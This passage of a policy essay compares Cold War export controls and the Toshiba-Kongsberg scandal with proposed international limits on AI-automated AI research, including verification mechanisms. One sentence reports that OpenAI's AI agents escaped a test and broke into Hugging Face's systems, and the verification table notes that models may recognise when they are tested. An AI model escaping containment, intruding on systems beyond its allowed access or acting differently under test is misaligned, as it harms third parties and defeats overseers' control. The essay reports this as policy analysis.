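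This pressure could backfire. When Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration blocked American equipment for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to western Europe. It then extended the ban to European companies that used American technology. Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and honour their contracts. Reagan lifted it in November 1982, after a dispute that had hardly affected the Soviet Union.

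### Three lessons from Lind and Mastanduno

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, compare CoCom with US controls on chip exports to China since 2018 and draw three discouraging lessons.

First, export controls expand to cover more goods. CoCom's members wanted to restrict only military technology, but a strong civilian economy also supports an army, and each crisis created pressure to restrict more. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, American politicians discovered that Soviet troops were using trucks from a factory with Western equipment that officials had considered harmless.

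The Biden administration similarly promised a "small yard" of controlled technology with a "high fence" around it. But in October 2023 it extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and a kind of advanced memory. A former official told Lind and Mastanduno that keeping the yard small had meant a daily fight with other agencies. As the list of controls grows, officials have more licences to process and allied companies lose more sales, which weakens both enforcement and cooperation.

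The second lesson is that the target country gets much of the technology despite the controls. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were working to acquire foreign technology. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. The Defense Department estimated that these efforts cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

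Lind and Mastanduno think that central planning held the Soviet Union back more than CoCom did. Managers had to meet production quotas, and installing unfamiliar equipment could make them miss those quotas. Chinese companies face stronger competition and have been much better at using the equipment they get. For example, the chipmaker SMIC made fairly advanced chips with older equipment after it lost access to the newest machines.

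The third lesson is that controls divide allies, as they did in the pipeline dispute. Lind and Mastanduno expect the divisions to be worse now. The Soviet army stood on western Europe's border, whereas the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China. China is also the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals.

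CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, but the United States now negotiates with each ally separately. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and equipment in the time between the American and allied announcements of export controls. If one country announced a use limit before the others, developers elsewhere could similarly rush to finish as much automated research as possible before their own governments acted.

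### The case that CoCom worked

Galeev and Sastry describe many of the same failures but conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Some of the evidence that Lind and Mastanduno cite supports this conclusion. Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. In 1978 Maurice Mountain estimated that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics, though he was assessing a programme he had helped to run as director of the Defense Department's export control work.

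Much of the disagreement about CoCom is over what it was meant to do. It probably slowed Soviet progress, though nobody can separate its effect from that of central planning. The Soviet Union was still a dangerous military rival for four decades.

Lind and Mastanduno's evidence on this point supports a less pessimistic conclusion than theirs. If stolen technology helped to halve the American lead in a decade, Soviet industry must have been able to use much of it, and the technology that CoCom kept out would have been useful too. Blocked sales also attract less attention than scandals, so histories of CoCom tend to overrepresent its failures.

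Their suggestion that controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation is harder to support. Chinese companies have adapted, but nobody knows how fast they would have advanced with unlimited access to the best chips. One expert they quote estimated that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of the chips it could legally buy to match 1,000 of the banned ones, which would be a substantial cost.

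Many supporters of use limits would be satisfied with a delay, because they want more time for safety research. CoCom's record is somewhat encouraging for them, since it suggests that an agreement can cause delay even when the governments in it quarrel and some restricted goods get through.

### Machine tools under Wassenaar

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which lacks CoCom's veto, each government decides for itself whether to approve a sale, a principle known as "national discretion". The arrangement also has no named target, so its members never had to agree on whether China was a threat.

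American manufacturers soon complained that they were the only ones losing business. According to a column in the trade magazine American Machinist, the US government refused nearly half of the applications for licences to export machine tools to Chinese users in the mid to late 1990s, while European governments approved almost all of theirs. The Defense Department sometimes refused to let a Chinese factory buy a second five-axis machine identical to one it had bought the year before, because officials feared that the factory would use the extra capacity for military work. China bought its machines from Europe instead, and American companies became known as unreliable suppliers.

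The complaint identifies a real weakness, which is that governments can share a precise definition, down to the number of axes and the micrometre, and still make opposite decisions about the same sale. However, the column came from a representative of the American machine tool industry, which wanted looser rules. The approval rates may also exaggerate the difference, since the two groups of manufacturers may have applied to sell different machines.

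An agreement on AI could fail in the same way if every government adopted the same list of restricted research tasks but decided for itself when to exempt its own laboratories. Each would have a reason to grant exemptions freely, especially if it suspected the others of doing so.

### Whose consent a use limit needs

A developer outside the limit matters most if it can catch up soon. The time it needs is its distance behind the leader, in months, divided by the difference in their pace. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic was moving at about twice its former pace in October 2026, and would have moved at about 1.2 times that former pace without AI's help. If a limit slowed the leader to 1.2 and a rival kept moving at 2, the rival would gain 0.8 months of progress each month. It would close a six-month gap in seven and a half months and a two-year gap in two and a half years.

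The limit most urgently needs the consent of the few US companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Next come leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Leaving the Chinese developers out might be tolerable during a short pause, but a long one would give them time to take the lead.

Publishers of open-weight models would have to agree to a use limit before publication, because nobody can screen the requests that users make to a model running on their own computers. The limit could not cover models that anyone can already download. Each stronger open-weight release also makes a restriction like the one on Fable 5 less useful, just as a Swiss grinder of equal quality would have made an American embargo pointless.

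States that make or host chips could help get developers who refuse the limit to accept it. Taiwan manufactures most of the best AI chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. But Lind and Mastanduno report that a former US official said the Netherlands restricted its exports only "under significant duress". The US also granted waivers for the factories that Taiwanese and South Korean companies run in China. These governments might resist even more if they had to cut off customers because of how those customers did their research.

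Even developers who want a slowdown have a reason not to be the first to accept a limit. The table shows two laboratories a year after each has decided whether to accept one. The leader starts six months ahead, and each moves at a pace of 2 without the limit and 1.2 with it.

| Who accepts the limit | Position after a year | Advance of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Leader six months ahead | 24 months |
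| Both | Leader six months ahead | 14 months |
| Only the leader | Follower nearly four months ahead | 18 months |
| Only the follower | Leader nearly 16 months ahead | 24 months |

Each laboratory is in a better competitive position if it refuses the limit, whatever the other does. But if both accept it, neither loses ground and the frontier advances 40% less. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies.

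The table also shows that followers may object to a joint limit because it would keep the leader in front. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the related point that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A Chinese developer might well see an American proposal for equal limits as a request that it stay behind.

### What the laboratories have offered

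In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed to verify a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

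An offer like this suits a prisoner's dilemma because nobody has to go first. But it is only a statement of what Anthropic expects to do, and the hardest terms are still open. Anthropic also gives up nothing until others accept and someone builds the verification systems. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control. David Sacks was blunter: "you want the government to save us from... you" (Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*).

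In July, employees of several competing companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had about 1,337 signatures when Clark wrote about it in *Import AI 467*.

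The statement is specifically about automated AI research, and many of its signatories do that research. However, they ask for the ability to slow down later, and do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The laboratories that Clark lists are all Western, so the statement is weak evidence of what Chinese developers would accept.

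Amodei's September call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), went further. Karpf reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily.

A company can stop some work on its own. OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models after its AI agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But OpenAI was responding to a specific accident, so the pause is weak evidence that it would accept a lasting limit.

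The sponsors of three state AI safety laws have asked the laboratories to make the first agreement among themselves, on a framework for pacing their work (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, New York State Assembly, 2026). That would be quicker than a treaty, but competitors who agree to slow down together could face antitrust claims unless the government approved the arrangement.

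The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, doubts Anthropic's sincerity. Its November statement, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), accuses the company of warning the public about self-improving AI while telling investors that pursuing it is a "competitive advantage". The institute wants Anthropic to stop this work immediately and support a law that would make its competitors stop too.

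The conduct it describes is consistent with a sincere conditional offer because, as the table shows, a laboratory that would prefer a joint limit still has a reason to race until it gets one. The same conduct is also consistent with an offer that the company never expected anyone to accept. Anthropic could make the offer more credible by naming the developers that would have to join and the evidence it would accept from them.

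### What governments have proposed

On 21 September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later. The signatories want companies to let independent evaluators test models before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

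Such an institution could eventually oversee a use limit, but the call does not propose one. It also emphasizes testing before release, which leaves the same gap for unreleased models as the approval bills in Congress do. The United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not sign at launch. The Netherlands did, which matters because it makes chipmaking machines.

The Future of Life Institute welcomed the call but wanted more. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), its policy director, Mark Brakel, urged governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. He also urged them to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. The two requests fit together reasonably well, since governments can start pressing companies now while the hardware is developed. But if the pressure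 worked only in the West, it would produce the one-sided limit in the third row of the table.

In a declaration in Paris on 9 November, AI companies and several governments pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Sharing warnings could build some of the trust that a limit would need, but the pledge does not restrict research.

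Britain hopes to involve a wider group of countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, so the oversight principle could lead to a limit on automated research. The G20 is a more suitable forum than a group of willing allies because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so the least willing member may be able to keep the compact vague.

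### Binding the rival as well

CoCom's members were allies who faced a common threat, and they did not need Moscow's consent because they were restricting what other countries could have. A lasting use limit would have to restrict both the United States and China, and each would give up something it could otherwise do at home.

CoCom held together partly because Washington could threaten allies with the loss of aid or access to its market. That leverage would be much weaker against China, which can retaliate. A rival can also abuse its membership. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to Wassenaar's control lists and used the information that members share for intelligence gathering. An AI agreement with a CoCom-style veto could face the same obstruction whenever its definition of restricted research needed updating, which would probably be often.

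A rival may still have its own reasons to comply. China would share the danger if a Chinese laboratory lost control of an AI system, whereas the Soviet Union gained from every machine it smuggled in. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties despite their hostility because each wanted the other's weapons limited. Anthropic cites one of these treaties, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but warns that such arrangements took decades to build.

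The MIRI draft treaty discussed earlier would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. Two governments can negotiate faster than twenty, and these two have authority over most of the leading developers. If they agreed, they could together use CoCom's methods against any country that refused to join, with far more economic power than the United States had alone.

The United States could offer China better access to chips in return for applying the same limit. This has a partial precedent. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and had allowed them again by August, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on minerals. But if computing power is the main bottleneck in AI research, the extra chips might speed up Chinese laboratories more than the limit slowed them down.

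## How a violation happened and was found: Toshiba and Kongsberg

CoCom left it to its member governments to catch companies that broke the export limits they had agreed on. In 1981 Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway used false descriptions to get export licences for machines that cut ship propellers, and then sold the machines to a Soviet shipyard. Nobody reported the sale until the end of 1985, and Japanese police did not raid Toshiba Machine for another 16 months. By then American politicians were blaming the two companies for a new generation of quiet Soviet submarines.

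### Why a quiet propeller needs several axes

*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes two propeller sounds that reveal a submarine. One is the sound of cavitation, which occurs when the blades lower the water pressure enough for bubbles to form and then collapse. The other is a set of regular tones the blades make as they cut through the uneven wake behind the hull. Ira Dyer, a professor of ocean engineering, said that one watt of sound from a propeller in the Strait of Gibraltar could be heard off Virginia.

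Designers can reduce this noise by sweeping the blades back, so that different parts of a blade enter the rough water at different times. But swept blades curve and twist from hub to tip, which makes them hard to cut without the tilting cutter of a five-axis machine. A cutter held at a fixed angle cuts some parts of the blade badly and cannot reach others.

Tilting the cutter also leaves a smoother finish. Each pass cuts a groove, with a small ridge between it and the previous one. On a nearly flat surface the height of the ridge is about *s*²/8*R*, where *s* is the distance between passes and *R* is the radius of the groove. If the passes are 5 mm apart, a ball-shaped cutter with a radius of 25 mm leaves ridges about 0.125 mm high. A flat cutter of the same size, tilted by about six degrees, cuts a groove with a radius of about 250 mm and leaves ridges a tenth as high. A three-axis machine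 can't keep the cutter at this angle as the blade twists. Workers can grind the ridges away by hand, but this is slow and the result varies from blade to blade.

Five axes are enough to put a spinning cutter at any point and any angle. The largest machines in this case could control nine axes at once and cut propellers up to 11 metres across.

### The sale

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* ("Quiet propeller in a great-power storm") (Wicken, 1988) is the fullest account of the Norwegian side. In autumn 1979 the Soviet trade organisation Techmashimport asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, to find a supplier of milling machines. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, which was 50.8% owned by the electronics group Toshiba.

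The Soviet negotiators wanted four machines fitted with controllers from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer. They told both companies that the equipment had to be better than CoCom's rules allowed. Wicken does not know why the negotiators chose Kongsberg, but the company had recently sold 58 controllers to Atommash, a Soviet manufacturer of energy equipment.

Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam was already attracting attention from export control officials, so C. Itoh, a large trading house that usually handled Toshiba Machine's exports, took over the paperwork. Kongsberg signed its contract, worth about $2 million, on 24 April 1981. Toshiba Machine's contract was worth about $17 million and included five years of service and spare parts.

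CoCom's members could freely sell two-axis controllers, and national officials could license some three-axis ones. On 19 May 1981 Toshiba Machine applied to Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) to export a two-axis machine, the TDP 70/110, to an electric power utility in Leningrad. It was actually selling the nine-axis MBP-110. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that it was supplying a two-axis version of its NC-2000 controller, but supplied a nine-axis one.

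The companies also disguised the equipment itself. Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold* summarises an investigation that Toshiba later commissioned from two law firms. They found that the companies had altered the machines to a lower standard for shipping, and that Kongsberg's staff had restored them in Leningrad. Toshiba Machine then made a second sale without Kongsberg. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives details of both:

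| | First sale | Second sale |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the deal | April 1981 | April 1983 |
| Equipment | Four nine-axis milling machines | Four five-axis milling machines |
| Price | $17.4 million | $10.7 million |
| False description | Two-axis machines for a power utility | Drilling machines |
| Installation | Two by December 1983, the others later | All working by late 1984 |

All eight machines went to the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad.

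### Why the companies took the risk

Kongsberg's data division, which made the controllers, had hardly ever made a profit. When Kongsberg signed the contract, it was breaking up the division and threatening to close it, which it did in 1985. Bernard Green, the British head of its sales to communist countries, said Kongsberg would have lost the Toshiba order if it had obeyed CoCom's rules.

Many engineers also had little respect for the rules. Wicken found that Norwegian engineers disliked political limits on technology and suspected the United States of using CoCom to protect its own manufacturers. Green called the equipment practically obsolete. Some Toshiba Machine employees defended the sale by saying companies in other countries were breaking the rules too.

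This was partly true. Norwegian police examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974 and concluded that selling 112 of them had broken CoCom's rules. Confusion explains some of these violations, because CoCom's members did not agree until 1976 on how the rules applied to computer-based controllers. Most of the other controllers controlled only three axes, and Norway might have licensed them if Kongsberg had applied. Wicken judged that only 17 controllers gave the Soviet Union better manufacturing technology than the rules permitted. The Toshiba order was therefore one of the worst violations by a company that had been ignoring the rules for years.

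Engineers who build AI models could take the same attitude toward a limit on AI research. They would be best placed to notice a violation, but they might not report one if they saw the limit as a way to protect a competitor.

### From the tip-off to the scandal

Kazuo Kumagai ran Wako Koeki's Moscow office until the firm dismissed him. In December 1985 he wrote to CoCom describing the sale. Japanese officials said he had first demanded money to keep quiet. Kumagai said he wrote to protect the security of Japan and the free world, according to a newspaper headline listed in Congressional Record Index's *Toshiba Corp* (1987).

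Pentagon officials said that a series of clues had led them to the two companies. The two accounts are compatible, because American intelligence could have confirmed what Kumagai wrote. In both accounts, no licensing officer or customs inspector noticed anything wrong.

*The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer who worked on the case and whose name the agency has withheld, shows how easily the Japanese government accepted the company's denials. The United States first raised the matter in the first half of 1986, using intelligence reports, and Japan denied the allegations. In December Fred Iklé, a senior Defense Department official, returned with better evidence, which Japan rejected on the basis of information from Toshiba. MITI had meanwhile closed its own inquiry without finding anything. Toshiba Machine employees had lied and destroyed documents during that inquiry.

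In January 1987 American officials presented their evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris. Norway's trade ministry checked Kongsberg's applications and found no sign of a violation, because Kongsberg had falsified them. Johan Jørgen Holst, Norway's defence minister, later said his government had been sceptical because there had been "several calls before about wolves where there were no wolves". Officials were also used to catching small firms that smuggled goods through third countries, and they trusted large, well-known companies. Even a senior American defence official told the CIA that he knew Kongsberg and that it was clean, but he changed his mind when he saw the evidence.

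Norway's chief prosecutor ordered a police investigation on 27 February. Japan kept denying the sale until after the *Washington Times* reported it on 20 March. MITI then reopened its inquiry, and Toshiba Machine sent it more false statements, stamped with the company president's seal. On 30 April Japanese police raided 14 of the company's offices and employees' homes, and confessions soon followed.

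The CIA officer also describes how American officials used the evidence for their own purposes. State Department officials who wanted to pressure Japan asked the CIA to bypass the department's own Japan desk. When the evidence became inconvenient, the same officials insisted that every intelligence agency agree on each assessment, knowing that this would slow the work.

In August 1987 the CIA also reported strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, had been involved in transferring chip technology to eastern Europe since at least 1979. One of the suspected deals was the sale of a complete chip factory to Czechoslovakia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges*. Japan denied any wrongdoing, and a Defense Department official complained that the CIA should report only what it could prove in court. But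 governments often have to decide how to respond to a suspected violation before anyone can prove it, and a limit on AI research would probably raise the same problem.

### Penalties in Japan and Norway

In May 1987 MITI banned Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 communist countries for a year. King's College London reports an estimate that the ban cost the company more than $100 million. C. Itoh could not sell machine tools to these countries for three months, and Wako Koeki received a warning letter. Toshiba Machine's president resigned that month, and the chairman and president of Toshiba Corporation resigned at the start of July. In September Toshiba Corporation's own investigation concluded that the parent company had known nothing about the sales.

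The criminal penalties were much lighter. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700. This was less than a thousandth of the price of the first four machines. Two executives received suspended sentences of ten months and one year. The court could convict them only for supplying parts and software after the sale, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the sale itself had passed.

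Norway had a similar problem. Violating CoCom's rules was not in itself a crime there, so police charged Green with giving false information to the trade ministry. When the two-year limit for further charges expired in June 1987, police had charged only Green out of eight suspects. They charged others after a second investigation that autumn. The government closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, and Kongsberg replaced its chief executive and ended its trade with the Warsaw Pact.

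### The American argument over sanctions

Many members of Congress wanted to punish the companies themselves. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most imports from Toshiba, including products unrelated to machine tools. *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes how American companies that used Toshiba's components joined its campaign against the ban.

The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. In the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987), State Department officials expected automatic penalties to make allies less willing to cooperate and to invite retaliation against American companies. They also wanted to be able to weigh the possible harm to the United States before imposing sanctions. They warned that if Congress wrote detailed enforcement standards for allied countries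 into law, exporters could use them as a guide to what they could get away with. In September the White House (1987) added that the real problem was allied governments' weak control systems, which punishing two companies would not fix.

Japan's behaviour partly supports both sides. It passed a stricter export law on 4 September 1987, almost a year before Congress imposed any sanctions, so cooperation could produce reform without them. But Japan had repeatedly dismissed the evidence while the matter was private. It acted only when it faced publicity and a serious threat to its exports, so the threat of sanctions was probably more useful than the sanctions themselves.

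Congress passed a compromise in August 1988. That December, a White House order (1988) barred federal agencies for three years from buying from Toshiba, Kongsberg or their subsidiaries Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading, with some exceptions. The import ban covered only the two subsidiaries, so Toshiba could keep selling televisions and computers to American consumers.

The act also created penalties for future violations. The U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations* sets out sanctions of two to five years against foreign violators. The U.S. Code's *Title 50, Appendix* directed the president to seek compensation in proportion to what the United States and its allies had to spend on new defences. Where the mandatory sanctions applied, the attorney general could sue the violator and its parent company for the cost of restoring American military readiness. In theory, a company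 would have to weigh a $17 million sale against billions of dollars in damages, but a court would first need a reliable estimate of the harm.

### Changes to enforcement

Before the scandal, Norway and Japan had very few people checking exports. Norway had six licensing officials, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. Japan promised to double its export control staff to about 80, which most commentators still considered too few.

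Japan's new law raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and extended the time limit for prosecution to five years. It covered illegal services as well as goods, and brought other ministries into decisions that MITI had made alone. A new council began reviewing sensitive exports every week.

Norway proposed a ten-year time limit, penalties for accomplices and random checks on companies' internal procedures. It also planned to add export control experts to its customs service. CoCom's members held a special meeting in July 1987 on licensing and enforcement, and the United States and Japan began joint research on detecting submarines.

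Toshiba set up what the State Department papers call the first internal compliance programme for strategic exports in Japan. Its 300 or more subsidiaries now needed the parent company's approval before selling strategic goods. Other Japanese companies started similar programmes. These were useful because MITI could not inspect every shipment, but they still relied on companies to police themselves, and the original sale had succeeded because of that reliance.

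### Whether the machines made submarines quieter

American officials and politicians made dramatic claims about the damage. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion to counter it. Others said the machines had made Soviet submarines 20 times quieter. King's College London found damage estimates ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a reliable way to calculate the damage.

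#### Timing

Soviet submarines did become much quieter, but the change began in the late 1960s. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that many small improvements had halved the submarines' noise every three years. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction would take about 13 years, so it could have happened between 1970 and 1983, before the first Toshiba machines were working.

The Victor III, a Soviet attack submarine that entered service in the late 1970s, is an example of earlier progress. The National Interest's *The Victor III Class Submarine* attributes part of the submarine's quietness to mountings that insulated turbine noise. John Walker, an American naval officer who sold secrets to the Soviet navy, had also revealed how easily the United States could track Soviet submarines. *The Third Battle*, Cote's history of submarine warfare, dates the start of "acoustic parity" between the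 two navies to 1980.

By the time of the Tokyo verdict, US officials had made conflicting statements about whether Soviet submarine propellers became quieter before or after the sale. In the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, a government source said that Soviet "submarines started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in".

One piece of evidence for a sudden change was a story that an American submarine had followed a noisy Soviet one into port and found it much quieter when it left. Even if the story is true, a shipyard could have replaced more than the propeller while the Soviet submarine was in port.

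#### Other machines and other causes

The shipyard may not have needed Toshiba's machines to cut propellers. Toshiba said its employees had seen French machines there, including one milling a "very twisted propeller". Toshiba had a reason to say so, but Norwegian police records support part of the claim. Between 1974 and 1976, Kongsberg supplied five-axis controllers to the Baltic Shipyard and other Soviet customers through a French company, mostly for machines that cut propellers and turbine blades. The French machines could still have been less precise than the Japanese ones.

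US officials also changed their minds about which of Toshiba's machines mattered. At first they blamed the nine-axis machines, but they later thought the shipyard used these for aircraft carriers and cut submarine propellers on the smaller five-axis ones. If so, the nine-axis sale, which included Kongsberg's controllers and caused most of the scandal, may have had little to do with quieter submarines.

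Propellers were also only one source of noise. Wicken thinks machinery was probably the main source in nuclear submarines, though he had no access to secret measurements. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, said that Soviet advances in submarine technology were "by and large not stolen or bought from the United States". But he also thought foreign technology had helped with acoustics and manufacturing, and the help with manufacturing fits the Toshiba case.

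#### More propellers instead of better ones

The best-supported claim is that the machines helped the Soviet Union make good propellers faster. Norwegian and American experts seem to have agreed that Soviet workers could already finish a quiet propeller by hand. American manufacturers still did much of this work by hand. But hand finishing took so long that the Soviet Union could not make enough quiet propellers for a fleet of about 300 submarines.

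If a country could finish six quiet propellers a year by hand and 20 with the new machines, refitting 300 submarines would take 15 years instead of 50. These figures are invented, but they show how a machine can matter a great deal just by speeding up work its buyer could already do. A laboratory could gain in the same way by using a restricted AI model to run experiments it already knew how to design.

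The CIA officer's article does not estimate how much noise the machines removed. It reports that many people in the Defense Department "used and leaked" the CIA's information to argue for more spending on submarines, which is a reason to distrust the highest estimates. The United States had spent or budgeted $15 billion on new ways to detect submarines between 1983 and 1987, so it would have had to pay part of the cost even without the Toshiba sale. The machines probably did some harm, but the public evidence does not support blaming them for most of the improvement in Soviet submarines.

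### Where officials could have caught the sale

Officials missed several chances to stop the sale or discover it sooner. Each suggests a question to ask about any licensing system, including one for AI research:

- Does the application include the figure that the rule depends on? In 1977 Kongsberg gave Norway's trade ministry a product list with a note that the NC-2000 was not restricted. Later applications cited this list without giving the number of axes. A licence that named an AI model but not the work it would do would have the same weakness.
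- Does anyone check the description against another source? Toshiba Machine's sales brochures did not include the TDP 70/110, but none of MITI's inspectors questioned the application.
- Can an inspector recognise the item? Customs officers in Japan and Norway had no means of examining such equipment and relied on the companies' papers. Because the companies had altered the machines for shipping, an inspector might have had to test the controllers as well as look at them.
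- Does the licensing office have a reason to approve the sale? MITI was responsible for promoting Japanese industry as well as for controlling its exports. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that its staff had even advised Toshiba Machine on how to get round CoCom's rules.
- Does anyone check what happens after delivery? Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to the Soviet Union over 18 months to install the first four machines. A visit to the stated address, or questions to the engineers, could have revealed that they were working in a shipyard.
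- Can investigators get evidence without relying on the suspect? MITI asked Toshiba Machine for an explanation and accepted it, while the police later seized enough documents to fill two rooms.
- Does the time limit for prosecution allow for violations that stay hidden for years? Japan's three-year limit ran from the sale. Under the 1988 American act, the government could sue for damages within three years of a violation or one year of discovering it, whichever was later.

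## Checking that forbidden AI research is not taking place

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg shipped enormous machines to Leningrad and sent engineers to install them, yet the sale came to light only because an informant reported it. AI research leaves even less evidence, because people and AI agents can write code, run experiments and keep the results without anything leaving the building. An inspector therefore has to rely mostly on indirect signs.

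### What an inspector could observe

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Large training runs or long series of experiments | Small groups of chips look like ordinary equipment |
| Staff | Secret projects and unusual hiring | Few people may know about a project |
| Code | New training methods | A violator can write it on other machines |
| Experiment logs | What researchers tested, and whether people or AI ran the tests | The company keeps the logs and could alter them |
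| Model behaviour | Abilities that permitted work cannot explain | Nobody can predict abilities precisely, and models may recognise a test |

Most work on verification assumes that certain research is banned no matter who does it. Some of the evidence it relies on is less useful for enforcing a limit on using AI to do research. If people are allowed to redesign a training method but AI agents are not, the same code could be legal or illegal depending on who did the redesign. Inspectors then need to know how the work was done, which makes the agents' logs more important than the code.

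### Twenty-eight ways to check

The fullest list of options comes from Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Scher starts from the MIRI draft treaty but leaves open exactly which research governments would forbid. The paper considers three kinds of violator:

- secret government projects with excellent security, perhaps using data centres that inspectors do not know about
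- established developers such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which are highly capable but well known and generally law-abiding
- rogue academics and other researchers with few resources, who would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach to AI.

Scher then lists 28 mechanisms in four groups, with the most promising first in each group.

| Group | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Finding secret projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known targets; intelligence to find unknown targets; interviews; international search warrants; leaders' public insistence on compliance; lie detection; sting operations |
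| Monitoring declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from several employees; advance review of research plans; review before publication; education for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in ability; secure workplaces |
| Checking the use of declared chips (5) | Review of training runs for new methods; monitoring of what models are asked and answer; review of training data; monitoring for forbidden experiments; restricting chips to approved models |
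| Preventing spread (3) | Preventing the development of models that can do AI research; preventing such models from spreading; securing algorithms and data |

Five of the 28, including everything in the last group, reduce the chance of a violation but do not reveal one, so they are not verification in the usual sense.

Scher warns that some of the mechanisms are not ready and that others may prove undesirable. Governments could start interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work fairly easily. Most checks on chips still need a lot of research. Signed statements take little effort, but Scher expects them to fail against a competent violator, and Toshiba Machine's false statements carried its president's seal.

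A ban might also be partly effective even without inspectors, because most companies and researchers obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on forbidden research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. The figure also measures only effort, so we can infer little from it about how much progress a small group with strong AI models could make.

### How few chips the research needs

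*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much computing power AI research takes. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, identified 36 innovations used to train two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated the computing power used to develop each innovation from the paper that introduced it.

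About half of the innovations needed no more than eight H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia. Limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would also have ruled out only about half. Scher puts that limit at around 10²¹ operations. Eight H100s running at half speed could perform that many in about three days.

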